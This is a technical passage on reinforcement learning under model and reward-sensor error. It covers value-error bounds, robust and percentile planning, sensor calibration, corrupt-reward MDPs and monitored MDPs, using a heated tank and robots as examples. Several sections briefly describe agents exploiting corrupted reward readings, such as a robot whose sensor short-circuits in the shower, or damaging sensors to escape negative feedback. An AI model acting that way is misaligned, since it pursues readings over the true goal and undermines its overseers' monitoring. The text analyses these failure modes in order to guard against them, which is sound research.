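The bound on the transition term is too generous, though. Lobel and Parr point out that the usual proof lets the agent's estimate misplace a fresh $\epsilon_P$ of probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all the probability there is. They track how much the two predicted distributions still overlap, and show that each step preserves at least a fraction $1 - \epsilon_P/2$ of the overlap. This leads to the exact worst case,

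$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_P/2)}.$$

The table compares the two bounds when only the reward or only the transitions are wrong, again with $\gamma = 0.99$.

| Size of error ($\epsilon_R$ or $\epsilon_P$) | Reward wrong | Transitions wrong, simulation lemma | Transitions wrong, exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 4.95 | 4.7 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
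| 0.05 | 5 | 247.5 | 71.2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 495 | 83.2 |

The value error can never exceed 100, so the exact bound levels off. The simulation lemma's transition bound exceeds 100 for errors of 0.05 or more, so it is uninformative in that range. The values in the reward column are proportional to the error at every error size.

A simple example reaches the bound exactly. In the true MDP, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, so its value is 100. The agent's estimate of the MDP is identical except for a 0.5% chance at each step of moving permanently to a state with zero reward. This lowers the estimated value to 66.9.

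These are worst cases, and the ratio of 33 or 50 to 1 isn't a general rule. An error of 0.01 in a reward and a summed error of 0.01 in transition probabilities are different kinds of quantity, and a cheap reward sensor might easily be wrong by 0.3 in a system whose dynamics are known almost perfectly. The damage from a transition error also depends on which states the agent confuses. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with three possible next states, two worth 0.25 each and one worth $-1$. Shifting probability between the two equal states doesn't affect the value, but underestimating the probability of the bad state does.

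An agent can choose a good policy despite a large value error. For example, a sensor that reads 0.01 too high everywhere produces the full value error of 1 but doesn't change the ranking of policies. Lobel and Parr show that an agent that finds the best policy for the wrong MDP loses at most twice the bound on the value error. For an error of 0.01, the loss is at most 2 if the error is in the reward and at most about 66 if it is in the transitions.

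Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, derive a similar bound for agents that practise inside a learned simulation, with one learned model for the dynamics and another for the reward. They assume deterministic dynamics and measure a dynamics error as a distance between the predicted and the actual next state. Let $L_f$, $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ be limits on how steeply the next state, the reward and the policy's action respond to small changes in their inputs. If $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi) < 1$, the value error is at most

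$$\frac{\epsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma L_r (1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\big)}\, \epsilon_{\text{dyn}}.$$

The factor multiplying the reward error depends only on the discount, whereas the factor multiplying the dynamics error depends on the system and can be larger or smaller than the reward factor. For example, if $\gamma = 0.99$ and the policy's action doesn't depend on the state ($L_\pi = 0$), the reward factor is 100. The dynamics factor is about 908 when $L_f = 0.9$ and $L_r = 1$, but only about 20 when $L_f = 0.5$ and $L_r = 0.1$. A stable system with a gently varying reward can therefore be more sensitive to reward errors than to dynamics errors of the same numerical size.

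Timor and colleagues checked the bound in 525 simulated cases. It held in all of them but was usually very loose, with a median of about 65 times the actual value error. Both bounds are more useful for showing how errors accumulate than for predicting their size.

### Planning with the uncertainty

Designers who know roughly how wrong their numbers might be can plan for it. One way is to ask for a policy whose value is very likely to be high. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, study criteria of this kind. The basic version chooses a policy $\pi$ and a guaranteed value $y$ together:

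$$\max_{\pi,\, y}\ y \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\big(V^\pi \ge y\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The probability is over the designers' beliefs about the unknown rewards or transitions, because $V^\pi$ already averages over the randomness of individual runs. With $\delta = 0.05$, the designers get a policy and a value that they can be 95% confident the policy's expected return will reach. Setting $\delta = 0$ gives the worst case, and $\delta = 0.5$ gives the median.

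Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019), in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, report that Delage and Mannor found the general problem intractable, but found efficient methods for when the rewards follow a Gaussian distribution or when the transition probabilities out of different states have independent Dirichlet distributions (a standard way to describe beliefs about probabilities estimated from counts). Behzadian and colleagues, who treat only uncertain transitions, cite Delage and Mannor as showing that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The two accounts are compatible if the efficient method for Dirichlet transitions is an approximation.

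The occupancy identity explains why Gaussian rewards are manageable. When the dynamics are known, each policy has a fixed occupancy measure $d$, and its value is a weighted sum of the uncertain rewards. A weighted sum of jointly Gaussian quantities is itself Gaussian. The value that the policy reaches with 95% probability is therefore

$$\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\mu(s,a) - 1.645\,\sigma(d),$$

where $\mu(s,a)$ is the expected reward and $\sigma(d)$ is the standard deviation of the whole sum. The constraints on $d$ are linear, as before, and the expression to maximise is concave, so standard convex-optimisation software can find the best policy. This argument doesn't carry over to uncertain transitions, because the value isn't a weighted sum of transition probabilities. It doesn't cover every kind of uncertain reward either, since it relied on the Gaussian shape.

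Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, find a similar divide when designers want to balance performance if their best guess is right against performance in the worst case. If only the rewards are uncertain, an extension of linear programming computes every efficient compromise. If the transitions are uncertain, the best compromise may depend on how the agent reached its current state, which makes the problem much harder in general.

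In their example, an agent starts on one of two routes with equal probability and may come to a junction, where it can take a safe reward of 5 or a gamble that yields 8 on the best guess and 4 in the worst case. On the best guess, route A bypasses the junction and yields 10, but in the worst case it leads to the junction. Route B always leads there. The designers maximise the sum of the best-guess and worst-case rewards.

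An agent that arrives by route A should take the safe reward of 5, because the junction matters on that route only in the worst case, where the gamble yields 4. An agent that arrives by route B should gamble, since $8 + 4$ beats $5 + 5$. The best action at the junction therefore depends on how the agent got there, even though the state is the same.

A different approach, *robust* planning, prepares for the worst reward or transitions within a set that the designers specify. Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, show that robustness to reward error is equivalent to *regularisation*, which means subtracting a penalty that depends on the policy. Suppose the errors in the rewards of the different actions in state $s$ form a list whose length (the square root of the sum of squares) is at most $\alpha$. The most that such errors can reduce the policy's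 average reward in that state is

$$\alpha\, \lVert \pi_s \rVert = \alpha \sqrt{\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)^2},$$

because the worst errors fall most heavily on the actions that the policy uses most. A policy that always takes one action pays a penalty of $\alpha$. One that splits its choices evenly between two actions pays only $0.71\alpha$, since the errors can't concentrate on one action that it relies on. The planner can subtract this penalty at each step and otherwise proceed much as usual.

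Many training methods already use penalties of this type. Derman and colleagues work out the set of reward errors that corresponds to each of several common ones, including the penalty for straying from a reference policy, mentioned earlier in connection with noisy grades. These sets change with the policy, so the penalties don't amount to protection against a fixed range of sensor error.

Error in the transitions adds a second penalty. If $\beta$ limits the length of the list of transition errors in state $s$, the total becomes

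$$\alpha\,\lVert \pi_s \rVert + \gamma\,\beta\,\lVert v \rVert\,\lVert \pi_s \rVert,$$

where $\lVert v \rVert$ is the length of the list of all the states' values. The planner needs the values to compute the new penalty, but the penalty also changes the values. Derman and colleagues can still solve the two together by repeated updating if $\beta$ is small enough. One of their conditions requires it to be below $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma\sqrt{|S|})$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 100 states, that is about 0.001. There is no such condition on $\alpha$.

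Within those limits, handling transition error needn't take much computation. On a 5-by-5 maze with uncertain rewards and transitions, Derman and colleagues evaluated a policy in 0.02 seconds using penalties, compared with 54.8 seconds for a conventional robust method that gave the same values. Even so, the penalty for reward error depends only on the policy, while the penalty for transition error also depends on the values of the states the agent might reach.

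These planning results apply to uncertain rewards whatever the cause, but they can mislead when the rewards depend on a shared sensor. Suppose the tank's agent chooses between two heater settings, and the only reward error is a constant bias of up to 0.1 from the thermometer. In the worst case both rewards are overstated by 0.1, so every policy has the same penalty of 0.1 and robust planning chooses the same policy as ordinary planning. But a designer who uses the formula above has to set $\alpha = 0.14$ to include an error of 0.1 in both rewards. That value also allows errors that favour one setting over the other, and the planner may then mix the two settings to guard against errors that a constant bias can't produce. Mixing actions helps when their errors are at least partly independent, but here both rewards share the thermometer's bias.

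### What would reveal the error

Ordinary operation tends to expose a wrong model of the dynamics. Suppose the designers believe that $g$ is 2 when it is really 2.2. At 28 kW they predict 76 °C, but the liquid settles at 81.6 °C. Even a thermometer that reads a degree low would show 80.6 °C on average, and averaging a hundred readings reduces the noise to only 0.2 °C. The designers can therefore tell from the agent's own log that their prediction is wrong.

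A biased reward sensor may never produce such a conflict. An agent that learns to predict its reward from the thermometer's readings learns the true reward plus the bias. Later readings contain the same bias, so the agent's predictions match them on average. Prediction error, the usual warning sign of a bad model, therefore doesn't reveal the bias. The next section discusses what other data might reveal.

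Timor and colleagues prove that zero-mean noise in the reward does not change the average direction of the agent's updates during training, and that averaging over more simulated runs reduces the variance the noise adds. More runs do not remove the effect of a systematic reward error that changes the direction of the updates.

They also calculate how to divide a fixed budget between data about the dynamics and data about the reward, assuming that both errors fall towards zero as samples accumulate. If reward samples become cheaper, for instance, the best division shifts towards buying more of them. With a biased instrument, however, the reward error would stop falling once it reached the size of the bias. Buying more reward samples would then waste money that could be better spent on calibrating the thermometer or replacing it with a better one.

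If the true reward function is unknown but the sensor is accurate, the agent can learn the reward the same way it learns the dynamics, by trying actions, seeing the correct results and improving its estimate. Errors about the dynamics can also go unnoticed in states the agent never visits, but visiting those states would expose them, whereas a constant sensor bias stays hidden however often the agent revisits a state. What the agent can learn from evidence therefore depends on whether it observes a quantity accurately, not on whether that quantity is a reward.

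### Cases that blur the distinction

In the tank, one thermometer supplies both the reward and the information about the dynamics. Suppose $g$ is 2, the thermometer reads 1 °C low, and the designers estimate $g$ from many readings at 28 kW. The liquid is at 76 °C and the average reading is 75 °C, so their estimate is $55/28 \approx 1.964$ instead of 2. A bias of $b$ shifts the estimate by $b/28$, or about 0.036 for each degree.

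This is small compared with the designers' original range of 1.8 to 2.2, but it matters near the limit. A controller that used 1.964 to choose the power for exactly 80 °C would pick 30.5 kW, and the liquid would settle at 81.1 °C. More readings at 28 kW wouldn't correct the estimate, but a reading with the heater off would help because the liquid would then be at a known 20 °C.

In the example, a single fault causes both kinds of error. The thermometer's bias is a sensing error. The wrong estimate of $g$ is an error about the dynamics, even though it came from the thermometer, because it leads to wrong predictions about the liquid. Whenever the reward reads low, the estimate of $g$ is low too, so designers who treat the two errors as independent will misjudge how likely they are to occur together.

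Drift is harder to classify. If the thermometer's bias changes from day to day, one can define the tank's state as both the temperature and the current bias. The bias then has its own dynamics, such as rising by 0.1 °C a day, and the agent can't observe it directly, so the problem becomes a partially observable MDP. An unknown drift rate is now formally uncertainty about the dynamics, so redefining the state has apparently turned a sensing error into model uncertainty without changing the thermometer.

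Even when the bias is treated as part of the state, the true reward depends on the temperature and not on the bias, while the reading depends on both. An agent with this enlarged state can account for the drift only if its designers define the true reward in terms of the temperature. If they leave the reading as the reward, the enlarged model only helps the agent predict misleading readings.

One can also turn uncertainty about an ordinary reward into uncertainty about transitions. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise. If we split each possible next state into two copies, "rewarded" and "unrewarded", and keep the agent's future the same from both, then the reward for reaching each copy is known and the unknown probability becomes a transition probability.

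Relabeling the error as a transition error doesn't make it more damaging, even though the simulation lemma gives a much larger bound for transition errors. The two copies differ in value only by the single reward of 1. Misjudging the chance of that reward by 0.01 therefore shifts the estimated value by 0.01 per step, or 1 in total at $\gamma = 0.99$, exactly as it did when it was a reward error. In the example that reached the exact bound, a mistaken transition led to a state whose value was lower by 100. Transition errors compound when the possible next states lead to very different future rewards.

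The distinction is sharp when changing the sensor, with the actions held fixed, does not affect what happens to the system. Replacing the tank's thermometer at a fixed heater power meets this condition. A probe that conducts noticeable heat out of a small tank does not meet it, because replacing the probe changes both the readings and the temperature. A sensor whose reading triggers a shutdown also fails the condition, unless the shutdown is counted as part of the policy.

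Designers can treat a drifting bias as part of the state, or an uncertain reward as a transition, if that makes computation easier, but ease of computation should not determine which quantity they maximise. If the goal is to maximise the liquid's temperature, a high reading from a faulty thermometer has no value, however the state is defined.

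## What data can and cannot reveal about a reward sensor's errors

Averaging a hundred readings from the tank's thermometer reduces the noise from 2 °C to 0.2 °C but does not change the bias $b$. At a fixed heater power, taking more readings therefore only gives the designers a more precise estimate of the sum $T + b$.

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if different values of it would produce different data in the long run. For the tank at a fixed power, $T + b$ and the amount of noise are identifiable, but $T$ and $b$ separately are not. To learn a quantity that isn't identifiable, the designers need either another kind of measurement or an assumption that rules out some of the possibilities.

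### When the true reward is random too

The amount of noise is identifiable only because the tank's temperature is constant. Suppose instead that the temperature varied from step to step with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The variance of the readings (the standard deviation squared) would then be $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$. A noiseless thermometer would give readings with the same variance if the tank's temperature had a variance of 5. If all the fluctuations are Gaussian, the two sets of readings would be statistically indistinguishable.

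Pass-or-fail readings have the same problem, as the two levers showed. If a robot succeeds with probability $p$, the readings reveal only the share of reported successes, $(1 - e_+ - e_-)\,p + e_-$, a single number that depends on three unknowns, $p$, $e_+$ and $e_-$.

Wang and colleagues therefore estimate error rates only when the true reward is fixed, so that all readings for a given state and action measure the same number. Suppose a robot repeats the same placement 100 times and the camera reports 70 successes. If the camera is right more often than wrong, the placement is a success and the miss rate is about 0.3. The readings can't confirm that assumption, because a failed placement with a false-alarm rate of 0.7 could also produce 70 reports of success.

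### A second sensor

Suppose the designers of the fluctuating tank add a second thermometer, whose noise has a standard deviation of 3 °C. At each step they now have two readings:

$$y_1 = T + b_1 + \varepsilon_1, \qquad y_2 = T + b_2 + \varepsilon_2.$$

The *covariance* of two quantities measures how far they rise and fall together. It is the average product of their deviations from their means. Constant biases don't affect it. If the two noise terms are independent of each other and of the temperature, the readings have only $T$ in common, so

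$$\operatorname{Cov}(y_1, y_2) = \operatorname{Var}(T).$$

Here the covariance is 1, and the readings have variances of 5 and 10. Subtracting 1 from each gives the two noise variances, 4 and 9. The designers can now separate the tank's fluctuations from each thermometer's noise, which they couldn't do with any number of readings from one thermometer. Because the noise is large compared with the fluctuations, they would need about 5,000 pairs of readings to estimate the covariance to within about 0.1.

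The second thermometer is less helpful with bias. The average difference between the readings is $b_1 - b_2$, so the designers learn the difference between the biases but not either bias. That difference can still be useful if they know limits on the biases. If it is 1.5 °C and neither bias exceeds 1 °C, the first thermometer must read between 0.5 and 1 °C high and the second between 0.5 and 1 °C low. If it is zero, both thermometers could be accurate or both could read a degree high.

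If the sensors only report pass or fail, the designers need a third one to estimate the error rates. Two cameras watching the same placements provide three frequencies (how often each reports success, and how often both do), but there are five unknowns, the success rate and two error rates per camera. Three cameras provide seven frequencies for seven unknowns, so the designers can solve for all of them, provided that each camera is better than chance, the robot sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, and the cameras' errors are independent given the true outcome.

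These calculations fail if the thermometers share a fault that makes their errors dependent. Suppose both run off one power supply, which adds the same random error to both readings, with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, and each thermometer's total noise is the same as before. The covariance between the readings rises to $1 + 2.25 = 3.25$. Designers who assume independence will estimate a standard deviation of 1.8 °C for the temperature instead of 1 °C, and 1.3 °C for the first thermometer's noise instead of 2 °C. Collecting more pairs of readings will make these estimates more precise but will not correct them.

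A constant bias shared by two sensors doesn't change the covariance of their readings. If the manufacturer calibrated two thermometers against the same faulty reference, both may read a degree low and agree perfectly. Agreement between sensors is evidence only against faults they don't share. Two instruments that work on different principles usually share fewer faults than two from the same batch, but they must still measure the same thing. Two probes in a poorly mixed tank may disagree because they are at different temperatures, even if neither is faulty.

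### Calibration against a known value

Calibration compares the sensor's readings with a value the designers already know. With the heater off, the liquid in the original tank settles at 20 °C, and a hundred readings at that temperature are enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.2 °C.

If the designers trust the formula $T = 20 + g\,u$, they can estimate the bias $b$ without switching the heater off. The average reading at power $u$ is $(20 + b) + g\,u$, so readings at two different powers determine the line's slope, $g$, and its value at zero power, $20 + b$. But extending the line to zero power magnifies the noise. With a hundred readings at 20 kW and another hundred at 28 kW, the uncertainty in the bias is about 0.86 °C, over four times what a hundred readings with the heater off would give. The estimate also depends on the model of the tank. If hot liquid loses heat faster than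 the formula allows, the fitted line will not pass through 20 °C at zero power even with an unbiased sensor, and the designers will mistake the difference for bias.

This method can't identify some errors even when the formula is right. Suppose the thermometer also has an unknown scale error, so that each true degree moves the reading by $k$ degrees. The line becomes $(20k + b) + k g\,u$, and its slope and starting value can't determine three unknowns, whichever powers the designers try. A reading at a second known temperature would let them determine all three. The scale error matters because a thermometer that reads 2% low is off by 0.4 °C at 20 °C and by 1.6 °C at the safety limit of 80 °C. If the designers corrected only for the error they found at 20 °C, the thermometer would still read 1.2 °C low at the limit.

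A camera whose errors vary from bin to bin is harder to calibrate. The designers need parts with known placements at every bin, or an assumption about how the errors at one bin relate to those at another.

### Errors that can take any form

What can an agent learn without any such assumption? To study this, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, define the *corrupt reward MDP* (CRMDP). Each state $s$ has a true reward $r(s)$ between 0 and 1, and the agent receives

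$$\tilde r(s) = C_s\big(r(s)\big),$$

where the *corruption function* $C_s$ may be different in every state. It involves no randomness, so a return visit to a state gives the same reading and repetition teaches the agent nothing. One of their examples is a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. There $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1, while in the other rooms it leaves the reward alone.

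"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures a policy's performance by *regret*, which is how much less true reward it earns than the best policy one could choose knowing the true rewards. Since the agent doesn't know which CRMDP it is in, the paper uses the worst regret across all the CRMDPs the agent considers possible. The paper proves that if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy (the *no-free-lunch theorem*).

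The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world. In the mirror world the true reward is $1 - r(s)$, and the corruption function first turns this back into $r(s)$ and then applies $C_s$. The agent therefore gets the same readings in both worlds and behaves the same way. If it earns a total true reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in the original world, it earns $t - G$ in the mirror world.

Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn in the original world. The best policy in the mirror world is then the worst one in the original, and it earns $t - m$. The agent's regrets in the two worlds are

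$$M - G \qquad\text{and}\qquad (t - m) - (t - G) = G - m.$$

These add up to $M - m$, so at least one is $(M-m)/2$ or more. The gap $M - m$ is the regret of the worst policy in the original world, so choosing the original world to maximize this gap proves the theorem.

Suppose the sensor reads 0.9 in one state and 0.2 in another. If the readings are accurate, the first state is better by 0.7. In the mirror world, where each true reward is one minus the reading, the rewards are 0.1 and 0.8, so the second state is better by 0.7. An agent that always stays in the first state loses nothing if the readings are accurate, but loses 0.7 per step in the mirror world. An agent that splits its time evenly between the states loses 0.35 per step in either world, and no policy has a smaller worst-case loss across the two.

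Wang and colleagues say their method for correcting rewards doesn't contradict the theorem because they assume that errors follow a stochastic model, the confusion matrix. That assumption isn't enough by itself, because a sensor that reverses every reward also has a confusion matrix, with both error rates equal to 1, and it produces the mirror world. To rule that world out, the designers must also either know the matrix or assume that the sensor is right more often than wrong.

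### An agent that allows for corruption

An agent might do better if it knew that corruption was limited. Everitt and colleagues therefore add assumptions that make the problem much easier:

- The designers have made sure that readings are accurate in certain *safe* states, and at most $q$ of the remaining, *risky* states are corrupt.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and can stay in a state for as long as it likes.
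- High rewards are common. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the risky states have a true reward below $\delta$, so at least half of them have a reward of 0.5 or more.

Everitt and colleagues then consider a Bayesian agent that knows the readings may be corrupted. It starts with a probability for each possible world, updates them as readings arrive, and chooses the policy with the highest expected *true* reward. Unlike an ordinary agent, it uses the readings only as evidence and does not try to maximise them. They prove that this agent can still do almost as badly as possible. For some sets of worlds that satisfy all the assumptions, its worst-case regret per step approaches $1 - 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of risky states. An agent that maximises the readings has the same worst-case regret.

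An example with ten risky states shows how this happens. Their readings are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and at most two of them are corrupt. The agent visits them all and settles on one based on its initial beliefs. It may choose the state that reads 1, or the one that reads 0.9 if it believes a perfect reading is likely to be corrupt. But in one possible world, the chosen state has a true reward of 0.1 and the state that reads 0.1 has a true reward of 1. This world satisfies the assumptions, because only two states are corrupt and high rewards are still common. The agent stays in its chosen state forever and loses 0.9 per step. With a hundred risky states and still only two corrupt ones, it could lose 0.99 per step. The safe states don't help, because in this construction they all have the lowest reward.

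The proof requires initial beliefs that lead the agent to prefer one state to all others once it has seen every reading. Almost all beliefs do this, though Everitt and colleagues note that some highly uniform ones may not. An agent that is indifferent between several states could choose among them at random. Everitt and colleagues also study a deliberate use of randomness called *quantilisation*, which a later section covers.

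The theorem concerns only the worst of the worlds that the Bayesian agent considers possible. On average over those worlds, weighted by their probabilities, the agent earns the highest possible true reward by definition. The worst world may be very unlikely if the designers have good grounds for their probabilities, such as maintenance records for hundreds of similar sensors. It deserves much more weight if they chose the probabilities for convenience or if someone is tampering with the sensors.

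Everitt and colleagues considered assuming instead that each reading differs from the true reward by at most some small amount, but rejected this because all their examples violate it. The tank's thermometer satisfies the assumption while it is working, since its bias shifts the average observed reward by at most 0.1. Even if the error could vary between heater settings within that range, an agent that maximised its average reading would lose at most 0.2 per step, because the readings could overstate its chosen setting by 0.1 and understate the best one by 0.1. But if the probe falls out of the tank, it measures room temperature, and the error can be 60 °C. A manufacturer's accuracy figure limits the errors only of a working instrument, while Everitt and colleagues' theorems cover cases where some instruments may be faulty.

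### Observing a reward from somewhere else

In an ordinary CRMDP, the agent can learn about a state's reward only by being in that state. If the shower corrupts the robot's sensor, every reading of the shower's reward comes from a corrupted sensor, and nothing the robot observes elsewhere can contradict it. Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled feedback*, in which an agent in state $s$ receives a reward reading for a randomly chosen state $s'$, possibly $s$ itself. Corruption now depends on where the agent makes the observation, so a robot in the kitchen could get an accurate reading for the shower.

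Their smallest example has two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of the states is corrupt. Suppose the agent observes both rewards from each state, and both times sees 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. If either value were wrong, both states would have to be corrupt, so both values must be true. An ordinary agent observes each state's reward only from that state. With the same readings, it could rule out true rewards of 1 and 0, since both states would then be corrupt, but 0 and 0, 0 and 1, and 1 and 1 would all remain possible.

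In general, the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than $2q$ states, where $q$ is the maximum number of corrupt states. With more than $2q$ states to observe from, the corrupt ones are always a minority, so a majority vote gives the right answer. The two-state example doesn't meet this condition, since it has only two states to observe from and $q = 1$. It still worked because the two observations agreed; if they had disagreed, the agent couldn't have told which was correct.

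Under the same condition, the Bayesian agent's regret per step falls to zero over time. The same agent could lose 0.9 per step before, so the improvement comes entirely from the data. The guarantee on learning speed is very weak, because the proof relies on the agent wandering at random until it has made every observation. With 100 states, four actions, and states up to 10 steps apart on average, the bound exceeds $10^{19}$ steps.

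Everitt and colleagues find this structure in several existing ways of teaching an agent what to value, all of which can give it information about states it isn't in. The agent can watch an expert's actions, read stories, or occasionally receive a careful human evaluation of some situation. These sources can also be wrong in ways that don't depend on the agent's state, as when a supervisor holds a mistaken view, and Everitt and colleagues say such errors probably need different assumptions.

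A safe observation point is often realistic for physical sensors. A factory can send some of the robot's parts to an inspection bench with a well-tested gauge, which gives accurate readings for placements at any bin. A limit on the number of corrupt states is harder to justify. It makes sense for local problems such as glare at one bin, but if the robot carries a single camera with a scratched lens from place to place, every observation point is corrupt at once. This is another case of a shared fault, so a vote among readings from a hundred locations doesn't help.

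The theory also assumes that sound observations agree exactly, but real readings rarely do because of noise. Using the median instead of a majority vote mostly fixes this. If at most $q$ of $2q + 1$ readings are faulty, the median lies between the lowest and highest sound readings, however extreme the faulty ones are. If one of the three thermometers falls out of the tank and the other two are sound, the median's error is no larger than that of the less accurate sound thermometer.

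Some sensors can measure the reward only in the system's current state. A thermometer in liquid at 60 °C, for example, gives no direct reading of the reward at 80 °C. The designers can extrapolate from cooler readings, which would help if the thermometer were wrong only near the top of its scale, but their estimate would then depend on their model of the tank.

### When the agent chooses whether to look

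The cases so far assume that the agent receives a reading at every step, even if it is wrong. But many sensors give no reading when they are switched off or out of range, and the agent's actions may determine whether that happens. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot that gets its rewards from the homeowner and from sensors around the house. If the robot spills water while nobody is home, it receives no negative reward, but the spill is still bad. The robot shouldn't conclude that spilling water is harmless, or that it can avoid bad outcomes by damaging the sensors.

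A *monitored MDP* describes this by adding a second process, the *monitor*, with its own states, actions and rewards. At each step the agent chooses one action for the environment and one for the monitor. The environment produces a true reward, and the monitor determines whether the agent sees it. The agent always sees the monitor's own reward, which can be negative to penalise the agent for observing the true reward. The agent's task is to maximise the total of both rewards, including the true rewards it never observes.

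Active reinforcement learning already covered agents that accept a penalty to see a reward. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) explains that in a monitored MDP, the agent may also have to plan ahead, for instance to reach a button that turns the monitor on. Missing rewards also differ from sparse ones. When most rewards are zero, the agent still learns something about its action from each zero, but it learns nothing from a missing reading.

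If the agent can see every reward at least some of the time, it can learn to predict rewards from the environment's state and action, and use the predictions whenever a reading is missing. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, compared this method with two simpler approaches for a simulated plant-watering robot that used neural networks. Watering a dry plant gave a reward of 1, and asking to see the reward carried a penalty of 0.2. The agent with a reward predictor soon stopped asking and came close to the best possible return.

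An agent that treated missing rewards as zero kept asking for monitoring throughout. Its mistake made watering a plant appear to earn 0 without monitoring and $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ with it. An agent that discarded all steps with missing rewards learned to ask whenever it watered a plant.

Exploration cannot reveal rewards that are never visible. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) have the agent assume that such rewards take the lowest possible value and look for the best policy under that assumption. But an agent that assumes the worst about an unseen reward may never try to observe it, even when it could. Their algorithm therefore sets aside some episodes for trying to observe rewards the agent hasn't seen yet.

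In those episodes the agent estimates how likely another attempt is to succeed. After $n$ failed attempts to see a reward, it uses the optimistic estimate

$$\mu = 1 - e^{-\beta/n},$$

where $\beta$ sets how cautious it is about giving up. With $\beta = 3$, $\mu$ is the largest probability of success that would still leave a 5% chance of $n$ failures in a row. It is 0.26 after 10 failures and 0.03 after 100, so the agent gradually loses interest in rewards that it probably can't see.

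Kazemipour and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of steps for which the agent follows a policy noticeably worse than the best cautious one. The bound is proportional to $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the smallest nonzero probability of seeing a reward. They also show, in a simpler setting, that this dependence is essentially unavoidable. A monitor that works 5% of the time can therefore require about 20 times as many steps as one that always works.

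In 48 simulated benchmarks, the algorithm did better than the previous best method in 43 and about equally well in the other five. In a separate grid test where some cells' rewards were permanently hidden, it learned to avoid those cells, while the earlier method kept visiting them. Pessimism worked well in this test because the hidden rewards were the lowest possible, at −10. The algorithm would also have avoided those cells if their rewards had been large and positive.

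Pessimism may be unnecessary if hidden states resemble visible ones. In one of Mohammedalamen and Bowling's experiments, the robot could see its rewards only in the left half of a room, but it watered the plants on both sides about equally well. Its reward predictions were as accurate on the right as on the left. They then added cacti to the right half only, where watering one cost 1 point. The robot never saw that penalty and watered the cacti about as often as the plants, although they looked different in its input. The average squared error of its predictions was now about two billion times as large in the hidden half as in the visible half. (The ratio is so extreme partly because the errors in the visible half were close to zero.)

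To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward predictors from different random starting points. They repeatedly drew ten predictors and improved the policy against the one or five most pessimistic of them. Cacti were now visible during training, and the hidden half contained unfamiliar plants. The careful robots watered the most tempting unfamiliar type about a fifth as often as a robot with a single predictor. These robots also watered ordinary plants slightly more often, which they attribute to the greater accuracy of an ensemble, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction came from caution and how much from better predictions. The method also relies on the predictors disagreeing about unfamiliar things, and predictors trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

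These algorithms assume that the monitor is *truthful*: the agent sees either the exact true reward or nothing. Mohammedalamen and Bowling leave noisy and adversarial readings to future work. A truthful monitor is similar to a safe observation point, except that using it may reduce the agent's reward. The tank's thermometer isn't truthful in this sense, but a technician with an accurate reference thermometer might be.

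Suppose a visit from the technician reduces the total reward by 5 units. Before the visit, the controller has to keep the average reading at 79 °C in case the thermometer reads a degree low. If biases in either direction are equally likely, this leaves the liquid at 79 °C on average. Once the technician has measured the bias, the controller can correct for it and hold the liquid just below 80 °C. Ignoring noise, this earns about 0.1 more reward per step, which makes up for the visit after about 50 steps. But if the reference thermometer is also biased, the correction will be wrong by the amount of that bias, and further visits with the same instrument won't reveal the error.

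## Methods that correct faulty reward readings

Once the tank's designers have measured the thermometer's bias, they can subtract it from every later reading. They can't correct individual reports from a camera that outputs only 1 or 0, because they can't tell which ones are wrong. But if they know how often the camera is wrong, they can replace its reports with numbers that are right on average.

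### Surrogate rewards

Take the camera with a miss rate of $e_+ = 0.2$ and a false-alarm rate of $e_- = 0.1$. Let $\hat r_1$ be the number the agent receives when the camera reports 1, and $\hat r_0$ the number it receives when the camera reports 0. These numbers should average 1 over true successes and 0 over true failures:

$$(1 - e_+)\,\hat r_1 + e_+\,\hat r_0 = 1,$$

$$e_-\,\hat r_1 + (1 - e_-)\,\hat r_0 = 0.$$

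Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $(1 - e_+ - e_-)(\hat r_1 - \hat r_0) = 1$, so the two numbers must be $1/(1 - e_+ - e_-)$ apart. Putting that gap back into the second equation gives

$$\hat r_1 = \frac{1 - e_-}{1 - e_+ - e_-}, \qquad \hat r_0 = \frac{-e_-}{1 - e_+ - e_-}.$$

At these error rates, a reading of 1 becomes $0.9/0.7 = 1.286$ and a reading of 0 becomes $-0.1/0.7 = -0.143$. Both averages come out right:

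$$\text{true success:}\quad 0.8 \times 1.286 - 0.2 \times 0.143 = 1,$$

$$\text{true failure:}\quad 0.1 \times 1.286 - 0.9 \times 0.143 = 0.$$

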